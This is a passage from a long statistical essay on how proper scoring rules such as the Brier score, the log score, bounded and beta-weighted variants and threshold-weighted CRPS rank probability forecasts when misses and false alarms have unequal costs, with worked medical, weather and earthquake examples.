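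| Client's threshold | Loss prevented | Extra elementary loss | Extra cost to the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, misled by A | 200 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 2%, misled by B | 50 | 0.010 | 0.5 |

A's mistake costs its client twice as much as B's, even though its elementary loss is half as large. Each elementary loss is a fraction of what that client stands to lose, and A's client stands to lose four times as much as B's.

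A threshold's weight therefore combines the number of people at that threshold with the amount each could lose. The Brier score's constant weight fits a group of people who all face the same loss and whose precaution costs are spread evenly between zero and that loss, so half of them would have to spend more than half of the loss to prevent it.

The same weight also fits a group whose precautions all cost the same but whose losses differ. Someone with a threshold of c then has a loss of 1/c times the cost of the precaution. The total matches the Brier score only if the number of people at each threshold is proportional to c. Only one person in 10,000 would then have a threshold below 1%, and three quarters would have thresholds above 50%. Fewer than 2% would have thresholds between 1% and 12.5%, the range that includes most of the orchard owners, road crews and airlines in Richardson's examples.

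Whether the Brier score weights all thresholds equally depends on the units used to measure costs. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (Brümmer and Doddington, 2013) sets the cost of a miss at 1/c and the cost of a false alarm at 1/(1 − c). The ratio between the two costs is the same as before, so the decisions don't change. But in these units the log score weights all thresholds equally, while the Brier score's weight peaks at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%.

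The log score's larger weights at low thresholds restore some of the missing stakes, but not all of them. A 50% chance of losing 1 and a 1% chance of losing 50 have the same expected harm, 0.5. Suppose a forecaster reports half the true probability in each case, and so understates the expected harm by 0.25 both times. The excess penalties are:

| | True chance 50%, forecast 25% | True chance 1%, forecast 0.5% | Ratio |
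|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0625 | 0.000025 | 2,500 |
| Log score | 0.144 | 0.0019 | 74 |

Both rules penalize the error about the likelier event much more heavily, even though the two errors understate the harm equally. To penalize them equally, a rule would need weights that rise faster than the log score's as the probability approaches zero.

The missing stakes affect only the ranking of imperfect forecasts, since the true probability still has the lowest expected loss at every threshold.

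### When every rule agrees

The weights don't affect which of two forecasters scores better if one has a lower average elementary loss at every threshold. That forecaster gets a better score under every strictly proper rule, because each rule's score is a sum of these losses with nonnegative weights. Statisticians say that this forecaster dominates the other.

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) proposes a graph, called a Murphy diagram, for checking whether the choice of proper scoring rule affects which forecaster scores better. It plots each forecaster's average elementary loss against the threshold. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster scores at least as well under every proper rule. If the curves cross, each forecaster scores better under some proper rules.

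To draw the curve, the evaluator multiplies the number of false alarms at each threshold by c and the number of misses by 1 − c, adds the results and divides by the number of forecasts. These counts change only when the threshold passes one of the forecasts, so the curve consists of straight line segments and a finite number of checks can establish dominance. Twice the area under the curve is the Brier score, and twice its height at 50% is the misclassification rate.

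For a single event with a known chance, a forecast dominates a rival if it lies between the rival and the true chance, because it is at least as good for everyone. If the true chance was 1%, a forecaster who said 0.5% would beat A under every strictly proper rule, since anyone misled by 0.5% would also be misled by A's 0.1%. A and B are on opposite sides of the truth, so neither dominates and the choice of rule matters.

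Ehm and colleagues describe more general results, which other statisticians proved. If two forecasters both make ideal use of their information, and one has all the other's information and more, the better-informed forecaster dominates. A forecaster who makes ideal use of some information also dominates anyone who uses the same information badly. This explains why the calibrated model in the lymph node example beat the three distorted versions at every threshold. The sensitive test and the calibrated model use different information, and neither dominates the other.

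Forecasts in real use are rarely ideal, and each forecaster usually knows something the others don't. Among the solar flare forecasts that Dimitriadis and colleagues compared, the US forecast has a lower loss than the Korean one at every threshold, so anyone choosing between those two should prefer it. But the Korean forecast has a better Brier score than the one from Trinity College Dublin and a worse log score (infinite, compared with 0.587). The loss curves of these two forecasts must therefore cross, and neither forecast is better for every user.

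A single threshold can hide differences that appear at other thresholds. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, simulated systems that combine two estimates of the probability that an answer is faulty, then decide whether to send it for human review. When the estimates rested on independent evidence, four ways of combining them led to the same decisions at a threshold of 50%, and so had the same misclassification rate. At 20%, the avoidable loss per decision was 0.165 for the correct method and as high as 0.182 for a method that averaged the estimates.

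Tammet and colleagues also checked the theorem numerically. Averaging the two probabilities worsened the log score by 0.0891 bits per decision (the unit when the logarithm has base 2), compared with knowing the true probability. They then added up the extra losses at every threshold, using the log score's weights, and got the same number.

### How much rankings change in practice

Researchers used to think that the choice of proper rule made little difference to rankings. Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, trace this view to comparisons of a few popular rules. They tested the view by comparing ten members of the public who had forecast world events on a website and had all answered the same 21 questions.

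The Brier and log rankings had a correlation of only 0.15, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The forecaster with the best log score came fourth on the Brier score. The forecaster who came third on the Brier score came last on the log score, because they often gave extreme probabilities and some were badly wrong. Leaving that forecaster out raises the correlation only to 0.38.

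Merkle and Steyvers also tried a rule that treats a false alarm as about three times as bad as a miss. Its ranking correlated at 0.81 with the Brier ranking, but its top forecaster was only sixth on the Brier score. The sample was small, with ten people and 21 questions, and Merkle and Steyvers acknowledge that rankings might change less in a larger group.

Their other test counted how many of 624 forecasters did worse than the average of everyone's forecasts. Under the Brier score, 519 of them (83%) did worse. The proportion was also just above 80% under other symmetric rules, including the log score. But under a rule with most of its weight on low thresholds, centered on about 10%, only 333 (53%) did worse.

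The difference arose from the website's questions, which defined the event as a change from the status quo, such as a new war or a fallen leader. The average forecast was good at predicting that nothing would change, but it gave too little probability to some of the changes that did occur. Individual forecasters predicted change more often and avoided some of the largest penalties. The well-known finding that the average forecast beats most individuals therefore depended partly on treating misses and false alarms alike. Switching from the Brier score to the log score would not have revealed this, since both are symmetric.

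Merkle and Steyvers found that once they fixed the relative cost of misses and false alarms, rankings were fairly stable if the corresponding threshold was between about 20% and 80%. Outside that range, where the thresholds for decisions about rare disasters usually fall, rules that assumed the same relative cost could still produce different rankings, depending on how tightly they concentrated their weight around the threshold.

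These rankings don't show whether anyone would have made better decisions under a different rule. Brümmer and Doddington measured decision costs directly, in software that judges whether a recording contains a particular person's voice. They converted the software's raw scores into strengths of evidence by stretching and shifting them by the amounts that gave the best proper score on about 120 million training examples. They tested the result on about 80 million other examples, counting errors only at two strict thresholds, where the software accepts a match if the evidence favors it by at least about 99 to 1 or 999 to 1.

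After Brümmer and Doddington reweighted the training examples to favor strict thresholds, the Brier score and one other rule led to lower decision costs than the log score, even though both put less weight on extreme thresholds. The boosting loss, which has the most extreme weights, did very badly. Stretching and shifting can't make the results accurate at every threshold, so a better fit at some thresholds means a worse fit at others. The log score's weight was spread more widely, and it gained accuracy at lower thresholds that weren't part of the test. Buja and colleagues had warned of a similar problem, that trying to do well at both extremes can mean doing badly at both.

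## Can known costs be built into the score?

The obvious way to build costs into a score is to charge more for misses. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, describe a version of this that Gerds and colleagues proposed in 2008. It multiplies the squared error by one number when the event happens and by another when it doesn't. Suppose a miss is 199 times as bad as a false alarm, so the multipliers are 199 and 1. A forecaster who believes the chance is p and reports q then expects a penalty of:

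199p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

This is smallest at q = 199p/(199p + 1 − p), not at q = p. Someone who believes the chance of disaster is 1% would do best by reporting 67%, so the rule isn't proper. The best report rises above 50% exactly when the belief rises above 0.5%, the decision threshold for these costs. In effect, the forecaster has built the costs into the forecast, so anyone with different costs can no longer use it.

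Weighting by threshold avoids this problem because any nonnegative weight gives a proper rule. An evaluator can put the weight on the thresholds that matter for a decision without giving forecasters a reason to misreport. Methods for doing this differ in how precisely the evaluator must know those thresholds.

### One threshold, or a curve

If everyone agrees on the threshold, net benefit at that threshold is enough to compare models. Vickers and Elkin developed decision curve analysis for cases where people disagree. In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), they sought a method that would account for clinical consequences but need only the data on which the models were tested. The method plots each model's net benefit against the threshold, along with the net benefit of treating everybody and of treating nobody.

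In the lymph node example, treating everybody has the highest net benefit of the four simple policies at thresholds below 2.4%. The sensitive test is best from 2.4% to 20%, the specific test is best from 20% to 71%, and treating nobody is best above that. A surgeon whose threshold is somewhere from 5% to 20% doesn't need an exact figure to choose between the tests, because the sensitive one is better throughout that range except at 20%, where they tie.

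Measures of calibration and discrimination are often not enough to choose between models. A later paper on confidence intervals for net benefit, also titled *Decision curve analysis*, describes two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One had the better AUC, 0.67 against 0.61, but was somewhat miscalibrated. A doctor couldn't choose between the models from those facts alone, but could by comparing their net benefits at the threshold the doctor uses.

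When decision curves cross inside the plausible range of thresholds, they don't show which model is better over the whole range. Averaging net benefit over the range would produce a single number, but Flores and colleagues object that the average has no clear meaning. Net benefit is measured in true positives, each assumed to be equally valuable to everyone. Two men might value surviving prostate cancer equally, but one might mind the side effects of treatment more. That man has a higher threshold, and even a treatment that saves his life is worth less to him overall than to the other man.

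Elementary losses avoid this difficulty if everyone would lose the same amount from a miss. Averaging net benefit instead multiplies each elementary loss by 1.05 at a threshold of 5% and by 1.25 at 20%, so the difference is small when thresholds are low.

### Spreading the weight

*Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) proposed the H-measure, a single-number replacement for AUC. The evaluator chooses one distribution of thresholds and applies it to every model, whereas AUC's threshold weights vary from model to model.

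For each threshold, the evaluator finds the cutoff on the model's scores that would have given the lowest loss. The evaluator then averages these losses over the chosen distribution and divides by the average loss of a useless model. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the H-measure, which is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0 for none.

The H-measure doesn't penalize miscalibration, because the evaluator picks the best cutoff afterwards. Ben and Carla, who sorted wet days from dry ones equally well, would get the same H-measure even though Carla's probabilities were badly overconfident. The H-measure is therefore unsuitable for grading probabilities that people will take at face value.

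The weighted Brier score of Zhu and colleagues uses the stated probabilities instead. For calibrated forecasts, a rescaled version equals the H-measure. Both methods usually take their weights from the beta family:

w(c) = c^(α − 1) × (1 − c)^(β − 1) / B(α, β)

Here α and β are positive numbers that the evaluator chooses, and B(α, β) is a constant that makes the weights add up to 1. The score is the weighted sum of the elementary losses.

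Setting α and β to 1 gives every threshold the same weight and produces half the ordinary Brier score. Without the constant, the family also includes the log score (α = β = 0) and the boosting loss (α = β = −1/2). When both parameters are above 1, the weight peaks at (α − 1)/(α + β − 2). Raising both while keeping that ratio fixed makes the peak narrower.

In one simulation, Zhu and colleagues compared two perfectly calibrated models with the same AUC and the same Brier score. With the weight Beta(2, 5), which favors low thresholds, one scored 0.073 and the other 0.096, because each model separated patients well in a different part of the risk scale.

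Zhu and colleagues also used data on 3,384 biopsies from 1,612 men whose doctors were monitoring their prostate cancer. A man with a low predicted risk could skip his next biopsy. They assumed that missing a progressing cancer is seven times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, which implies a threshold of 12.5%. The weights Beta(2, 8) and Beta(3, 15) both peak at that threshold.

One model was trained on the real biopsy results, and another on results deliberately corrupted with a 15% error rate in each direction, plus an extra simulated predictor. The second model had the better AUC (0.78 against 0.76) but overestimated the risk, with only 73 cancers for every 100 it predicted. The first model did clearly better on the weighted Beta(2, 8) score, at 0.088 against 0.096. The ordinary Brier score ranked the models the same way, at 0.152 against 0.156, but that difference was within the margin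 of error.

### A peak can mislead

Choosing α and β is hard, especially for rare events. Hand first suggested Beta(2, 2) as a standard weight, to be reported alongside one that reflects the researcher's own view of the costs. But Beta(2, 2) peaks at 50%, and researchers wrote to say that it didn't suit their data. The event occurred in 2.4% of cases in one dataset and 0.032% in another.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, agreed that a symmetric weight is wrong for problems like credit card fraud. Investigating a legitimate transaction might cost little more than a phone call, but missing a fraudulent one can cost thousands of dollars. Their new standard weight peaks at the frequency of the event. If one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, the peak corresponds to treating a miss as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

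But the distribution around that peak is so wide that it hardly changes the result. The following table uses several beta weights to score forecasters A and B, who said 0.1% and 3% when the true chance of disaster was 1%. For a client with a threshold of 0.5%, B's forecast leads to the better decision.

| Weight | Peak | Average threshold | Share of weight below 1% | Better expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
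| Beta(1, 1), as in the Brier score | none | 50% | 1% | A |
| Beta(2, 2), Hand's first standard | 50% | 50% | 0.03% | A |
| Beta(1.01, 1.99), the new standard for a 1% event | 1% | 34% | 2% | A |
| Beta(2, 8) | 12.5% | 20% | 0.3% | A |
| Beta(3, 15) | 12.5% | 17% | 0.06% | A |
| Beta(2, 200) | 0.5% | 1% | 60% | B |

The new standard weight peaks at 1%, but 98% of it still lies above 1%. Zhu and colleagues' weights for prostate biopsies fall to zero as the threshold approaches zero, so they put even less weight below 1% than the Brier score does. Under Beta(2, 8), B's excess penalty is 25 times A's, compared with five times under the Brier score. A weight that suits one decision with unequal costs can therefore make the ranking worse for another.

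Hand and Anagnostopoulos also offer a formula for researchers who can guess the threshold. If g is the guess, then:

α = (k − 2)g + 1
β = (k − 2)(1 − g) + 1

The number k expresses confidence in the guess, and the suggested default is 3. With a guess of 0.5%, that default gives an average threshold of about 33%. Getting the average down to 1%, as in the last row of the table, takes a k of about 200. (The paper also says that its new standard becomes Beta(2, 2) when the event happens half the time, but the formula gives Beta(1.5, 1.5) unless k is 4.)

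Few doctors or engineers could say whether their confidence in a threshold is closer to 3 or to 200. Flores and colleagues criticize beta weights in general for this reason, and suggest asking for a lower and an upper limit instead.

### Cutting off the irrelevant thresholds

Their bounded-threshold Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold between a lower limit a and an upper limit b, and no weight to any other. An evaluator can calculate it without adding up losses at each threshold. The first step is to clip every forecast to the range, which means replacing anything below a with a and anything above b with b. If y is the outcome, 1 or 0, the score is:

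[average of (y − clip(q))² − average of (y − clip(y))²] / (b − a)

The first average is the Brier score of the clipped forecasts. The second is the Brier score that a perfect forecaster would get after clipping, and subtracting it means that perfection still scores zero. With limits of 0 and 1, clipping changes nothing and the formula gives the ordinary Brier score. (The result is twice the average elementary loss over the range. The paper's main text leaves out the factor of two, but its appendix includes it.)

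Suppose a precaution costs 1 and experts think it would prevent a loss of between 100 and 500. The decision threshold is then between 0.2% and 1%. Clipping forecasts to that range turns B's 3% into 1%, which is the true chance, so B's expected score is as good as a perfect forecaster's. A's 0.1% becomes 0.2%, which makes A's expected score worse by (0.01 − 0.002)²/0.008, or 0.008. B ranks first, and everyone with a threshold in that range would do at least as well with B's forecast as with A's.

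A bounded log score works the same way. The evaluator calculates the log score of the clipped forecasts, subtracts the log score a perfect forecaster would get after clipping, and divides the result by the difference between the log odds of b and a.

The choice between the bounded Brier score and the bounded log score depends on what people disagree about. Like the ordinary Brier score, the bounded version assumes that everybody would lose the same amount from a miss, which Flores and colleagues list as a limitation. In the example just given, the uncertainty is about the loss, so people with lower thresholds would lose more from a miss. If the plausible thresholds are spread evenly over the range, the bounded log score suits that example better because it gives more weight to low thresholds, which makes up for the larger losses.

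Flores and colleagues used the bounded Brier score to answer Assel and colleagues, who had shown that the Brier score favors the wrong lymph node test. Over thresholds from 5% to 20%, the sensitive test scores 0.12 and the specific test 0.185, so the test that is better for the surgeon now has the better score. When they reproduced the whole comparison, the bounded score ranked the tests and models in the same order as net benefit at 5%, except for treating everybody. That strategy has a higher net benefit than the specific test at 5% but a worse bounded score, because it does badly at thresholds above about 12%.

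Much of the original criticism still stands after this answer. The bounded score ranks the tests correctly because somebody first decided which thresholds were clinically relevant, and Assel and colleagues said the Brier score lacked that information. But the reply does show that the problem is the Brier score's weights, and that an evaluator can change them and still have a proper score.

### The breast cancer study

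The bounded scores can also change which model an evaluator chooses. The drug tamoxifen lowers the risk of breast cancer but has side effects, so guidelines recommend it only for women whose risk is above a threshold. Experts disagree about the threshold. An older standard puts it at 1.66%, many papers use 2%, and the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends 3%.

Flores and colleagues compared four models on data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium. Two used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and one of these included breast density as a predictor. The other two used XGBoost, a machine learning method, and one of these was built for a decision threshold of 2%.

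| | AUC | Brier score | Log score | Bounded Brier score, 1.66% to 3% | Bounded log score, 1.66% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without density | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| Logistic regression with density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.155 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost built around 2% | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.193 | 0.000545 | 0.0123 |

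The last model has by far the worst Brier and log scores but the best bounded scores. Its bounded Brier score is 18% lower than the others'. Flores and colleagues report that the model still scores best when the limits of the range change moderately, but falls behind as the range widens towards 0% and 100%.

The result is less impressive when compared with treating everyone. The published bounded scores appear to leave out the division by b − a, since models with AUCs near 0.6 couldn't otherwise have scored so low. On that scale, recommending tamoxifen to every woman would add 0.03² − 0.0166², or 0.00062, to the score for each woman who stayed healthy and nothing for the others, for an average of about 0.00061. The model built around 2% beats that by about 10%, but the other three score worse than treating everyone, which requires no model.

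A well-calibrated model shouldn't do worse than treating everybody, so the other three probably underestimated the risk for many women near these thresholds. Recalibrating them might have removed much of the difference. Even so, an evaluator in this study who looked only at the Brier score would have rejected the most useful of the four models and would not have known that the other three did worse than treating everybody near these thresholds.

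### When the costs are known but the disease rate is not

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* addresses uncertainty about how common the disease is. It keeps the ratio of costs fixed and varies the prevalence, because developers often train a model on patients who are more likely to be ill than those it will later assess.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 50% chance of having a disease in a hospital where 10% of patients have it. The patient's symptoms have raised the odds ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1. In a clinic where only 1% of patients have the disease, the same symptoms raise the odds from 1:99 to 9:99, or a probability of about 8%. If the treatment threshold is 10%, the patient should be treated in the hospital but not in the clinic, even though the costs are the same in both.

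The evaluator sets a lower and an upper limit on how common the disease might be, adjusts the forecasts to each rate in between, and averages the resulting net benefit. The average weights the rates evenly on a log-odds scale, so if the limits are one in 10,000 and one in 100, about half the weight falls on rates below one in 1,000. With clipping, the calculation again reduces to a simple formula, this time based on the log score. The method assumes that the disease produces the same symptoms everywhere and that only its frequency changes. The cost ratio can vary at the same time, but the resulting formulas are slow to compute and hard to interpret.

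The paper tests a version of the score with equal error costs on predictions of death in intensive care. The model distinguished patients who would die from those who would survive better among African American patients than among white patients, but its probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for white patients. AUC reflects only how well the model separates the two outcomes, while the new score puts separation and calibration on the same scale. The public dataset included too few African American patients to show whether the pattern holds more widely.

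### What a narrow score leaves out

A score that counts only a range of thresholds is proper but not strictly proper. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by misreporting, but those whose estimates fall outside the range have no incentive to be precise. If the range runs from 0.2% to 1%, a forecaster who believes the risk is 0.1% can report zero without penalty.

Net benefit at a single threshold has the same weakness in its most extreme form. Zhu and colleagues took a calibrated model and exaggerated its predictions, pushing those above 30% higher and those below 30% lower. At a threshold of 30%, both versions had a net benefit of 0.384. The weighted Brier score with Beta(2, 5) gives some weight to every threshold, so it differed between the two versions, at 0.073 for the original and 0.076 for the exaggerated one.

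This imprecision is harmless if the thresholds never change. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* points out that a model needs to be calibrated only where the decisions are made. But a cheaper precaution or a safer drug would lower the threshold, and a forecaster's good record on the old range would be no evidence of accuracy on the new one. An evaluator can reduce the problem by adding a small share of the ordinary Brier score to the bounded one. The sum is strictly proper, but it gives forecasters only a weak incentive to be precise outside the range.

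A more serious difficulty is that people disagree about costs. *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that the ratio behind a threshold is typically subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients. In Zhu and colleagues' example of cancer surgery, a younger patient has more years to gain and might accept an operation at a 10% risk of progression, while an older patient might wait until the risk was 20%. If both have a 15% risk, only the younger patient should have the operation.

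Zhu and colleagues suggest finding the thresholds by showing doctors patients with estimated risks and asking whom they would treat. They add that the exact weight matters little, since Beta(2, 8) and Beta(3, 15) ranked their prostate models in the same order. That is a weak test, because both weights peak at 12.5%. With A and B, the range does change the ranking. B scores better with a range of 0.2% to 1%, but A scores better with a range of 1% to 3%, because clipping then turns A's forecast into the true chance and leaves B's at 3%. An evaluator should therefore fix the range before seeing the forecasts, since choosing it afterwards can determine which one wins.

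Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that the choice of weight involves an "intrinsic and fundamental arbitrariness". The Brier and log scores also have weights, so they share this arbitrariness, but with the advantage that nobody chose their weights to suit a particular forecaster.

### When a plain score is the better choice

A plain Brier or log score is the better choice when a forecaster publishes probabilities for many users. Suppose a weather service graded its frost forecasts only on thresholds between 10% and 20%. That would suit the road crews in Richardson's examples, whose threshold is 12.5%. But the service could report every 9% chance of frost as zero without affecting its score. Orchard owners, who should act at 2% to 5%, would then leave their trees unprotected.

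A plain score also makes sense when nobody yet knows what decisions the forecasts will inform, as in the early stages of building a model. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) argues that no measure suits every study and that the choice should follow from the study's aims. Some aims make the relative costs of errors irrelevant. If a hospital has 20 intensive care beds and will fill all of them, each additional bed given to a patient who needs it means one fewer miss and one fewer false alarm. Flores and colleagues show that the model that finds the most true positives then has the lowest cost, regardless of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

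A tailored score may also be little better than an ordinary one. In *Pandora's Regret*, Flores, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) designed a strictly proper score for doctors who test for one possible diagnosis after another until they find the right one. They ranked 597 image-recognition models by this score and by the simulated cost of the tests that each model would lead a doctor to order. The agreement between the two rankings, where 1 means identical, was 0.86 for skin lesions and 0.90 for eye conditions. For the ordinary log score, which doesn't use costs, it was 0.84 and 0.88. The gap became large only after the researchers artificially altered how the models divided probability among the wrong diagnoses. For skin lesions, the agreement was then 0.75 for the tailored score and 0.19 for the log score.

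The case for building in costs is strongest when one organization will use the forecasts for one repeated decision and can state beforehand a range of thresholds that lies far from the middle of the scale. The tamoxifen guidelines meet these conditions. Yet machine learning researchers seldom use even the plain scores. In the conference survey mentioned earlier, Flores and colleagues found them in fewer than 15% of papers on yes-or-no classifiers. Accuracy appeared in 56% and 61% of such papers at the two conferences where it was most common, and AUC appeared in 79% at the third, a health conference.

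Reporting two scores takes almost no extra work once the forecasts and outcomes are available. Hand's advice to give one result with the researcher's own costs and another with a standard weight works equally well for proper scores. If one forecaster does better on the bounded score and another on the plain score, a Murphy diagram will show at which thresholds each is better.

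## Why not score forecasters only on the disasters?

An evaluator can also make disasters count for more by giving extra weight to the forecasts that came just before one, or by ignoring all the others. Newspapers and public inquiries do this whenever they ask who saw a crisis coming. This method is cruder than choosing a range of decision thresholds and, unlike threshold weights, it rewards forecasters for exaggerating the risk.

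### Paying more when the event happens

Charging 199 times as much for misses, as in the earlier example, makes 67% the best report for someone who believes the chance is 1%. More generally, if an evaluator multiplies the Brier score by w whenever the event happens, a forecaster who believes the chance is p does best by reporting:

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

If p is 1% and w is 100, the best report is 1/1.99, or about 50%. A forecaster who honestly reports 1% expects a penalty of 0.98, roughly twice the 0.50 expected from reporting 50%.

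| Belief | Best report if w = 10 | Best report if w = 100 | Best report if w = 1,000 | Best report if only disasters count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% | 100% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 100% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% | 100% |

Switching to the log score doesn't help, because the same problem affects every strictly proper score. If the score is multiplied by w when the event happens, a forecaster who believes its probability is p has the same incentives as if they believed wp/(wp + 1 − p) and faced the ordinary score. Reporting that value therefore gives them the best expected score. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) takes this result from a 1982 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley.

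Forecasters do best by multiplying their odds of the event by w. A reader who knew w could recover their beliefs by dividing the reported odds by w, but only if every forecaster exaggerated by exactly that factor. If only disasters count, everyone has reason to answer 100%, so the answers no longer reveal what forecasters believe.

Threshold weights don't reward forecasters for exaggerating the risk, because they multiply the penalties for a person's misses and false alarms by the same number, whereas an outcome weight multiplies only the penalty for misses. Take someone who acts when the forecast is above 50% because the two errors are equally bad for them. An outcome weight of 100 makes their misses count 100 times as much as their false alarms, which would justify acting when the chance of disaster is above about 1%. The person still waits for a forecast above 50%, so the forecaster gets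 the best expected score by saying more than 50% whenever the chance is above about 1%.

Outcome weights can also arise by accident. A question such as "Will this war end before January?" can resolve as yes on any day, but as no only at the deadline. Metaculus awards points as soon as the answer is known, so impatient forecasters care more about their score if the answer is yes. Hoga and Lehmann compared 798 such questions with 775 whose answers came on a fixed date. When forecasters said 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on the fixed-date questions but 17.1% on the others. After adjusting for topic and comparing each forecaster's answers across the two types of question, Hoga and Lehmann estimated that events with a 70% chance got an average forecast of 70% on fixed-date questions and 79% on the others.

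Impatience probably explains only part of that gap. It would move a forecast from 70% to 79% only if the forecaster valued early points about 60% more than points at the deadline, and half of the forecasts were for less than four months ahead. Forecasters may also expect too much change. That would explain why forecasts were too low on questions that could resolve early only as no, which Hoga and Lehmann give as their reason for doubting that a bias in judgment is responsible.

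### The forecaster's dilemma

In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) recounts how a group of seismologists went on trial for not warning the public, despite protests from scientists around the world. In October 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. In November 2015 the Supreme Court in Rome acquitted the scientists but upheld the official's sentence, which an earlier ruling had reduced to two years.

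Courts don't try seismologists for warning of an earthquake that never comes, so a seismologist who only wanted to avoid a trial like this one would do best to warn every time, however small the risk. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, in which always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy if people judge forecasts only after disasters happen.

The demonstration used 10,000 simulated outcomes, each the sum of a signal that a good forecaster could see and noise that nobody could. The noise accounted for two thirds of the variation, and only 5% of outcomes exceeded 1.64. The ideal forecaster reported the signal. A second forecaster ignored it and always reported the overall average, zero. A third, the "extremist", saw the signal but deliberately added 2.5 to it.

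| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's error is ten times the ideal forecaster's over all outcomes, but the extremist has the smaller error when only the top 5% are scored. Those outcomes average about 2.1. An outcome that high usually needs both a high signal and a lot of luck. The ideal forecaster can't predict the luck, so the ideal forecasts for those occasions average only about 0.7. The extremist's average 3.2, which is too high, but by slightly less than the ideal forecasts are too low.

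Lerch and colleagues found that the ideal forecaster scores best again when outcomes are more predictable. That is true against an extremist who adds 2.5, but not against every smaller exaggeration. If noise made up only a tenth of the variation, a forecaster who added 0.2 to every forecast would still score better than the ideal forecaster on the top 5%.

The same thing happens with real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. A model that let its parameters change over time had the best scores overall, but a simpler one beat it in the quarters with the lowest growth or the highest inflation. Judged only on high-inflation quarters, all four models also seemed better at predicting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes no sense. Lerch and colleagues also cite Denrell and Fang's study of a *Wall Street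 Journal* survey, in which the economists who best predicted extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

Selecting cases by the forecast is safer than selecting them by the outcome. It is a sound way to check calibration, but it is less safe in a contest. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency comparing two systems on heavy rain, where one system's operators see the other's forecast before issuing their own. If the agency grades only the hours when either system forecasts at least 20 mm, those operators can get an hour graded by raising their forecast to 20 mm whenever they expect the rival's lower forecast to score worse. If it grades only the hours when the rival forecasts at least 20 mm, the rival's operators can prevent any hour from being graded by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm.

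### Scoring every level of rainfall

To emphasize extremes without rewarding exaggeration, an evaluator has to keep the quiet days in the sample. The usual method starts from the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which grades a forecast of a quantity such as rainfall. The forecaster gives a whole probability distribution, which implies a probability that rainfall will stay at or below any level z. The CRPS calculates the Brier score at each level and adds up the results:

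CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that rainfall will be at most z, y is the actual rainfall, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise.

The threshold-weighted CRPS, which Gneiting and Ranjan proposed in 2011, multiplies the Brier score at each level by a weight w(z). An evaluator interested in floods could count only levels above 30 mm. The "threshold" in the name is a level of rainfall, not a decision threshold, which is a probability.

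Suppose 10 mm of rain falls on nine days in ten and 50 mm on the tenth, and nobody can tell the days apart in advance. An honest forecaster gives 50 mm a 10% chance every day, and an alarmist gives it 50%. At each level between 10 and 50 mm, the honest forecaster's Brier score is 0.01 on an ordinary day and 0.81 on a very wet one. The alarmist's is always 0.25. Multiplying by the 40 mm between the two amounts gives the CRPS:

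| | Honest forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS on a 10 mm day | 0.4 | 10 |
| CRPS on a 50 mm day | 32.4 | 10 |
| Average CRPS over all days | 3.6 | 10 |
| Average over all days, counting only levels above 30 mm | 1.8 | 5 |

If we score only the 50 mm days, the alarmist beats the honest forecaster. The threshold-weighted score still favors the honest forecaster, because on ordinary days it penalizes the alarmist for putting so much probability above 30 mm.

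It also restores the right order in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues. When they gave the forecasters full distributions and counted only levels above 1.64, the ideal forecaster scored 0.018, the one who ignored the signal 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. (Whether such scores need less data to identify the better forecaster is a separate question.)

But the threshold-weighted CRPS doesn't address unequal costs. It uses the Brier score at each level, so if the 1% risk that forecasters A and B misjudged were a risk of disastrous rain, A would still score better at that level. Giving more weight to disastrous outcomes doesn't give more weight to people who should act on small probabilities, so an evaluator who wants to emphasize both needs to weight both.

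Gneiting and Ranjan's other proposal, the quantile-weighted CRPS, can supply the missing part. It weights quantiles of the forecast, such as the level that rainfall has only a 1% chance of exceeding. A person with a decision threshold of 1% should prepare for any level below that quantile, so weighting high quantiles more heavily gives more weight to people with low decision thresholds. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) describes this version as generally less useful because it emphasizes parts of the forecast distribution rather than particular outcomes. That objection is reasonable when the aim is to study extreme weather, but weaker when the concern is that misses cost far more than false alarms.

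### Censoring the ordinary days

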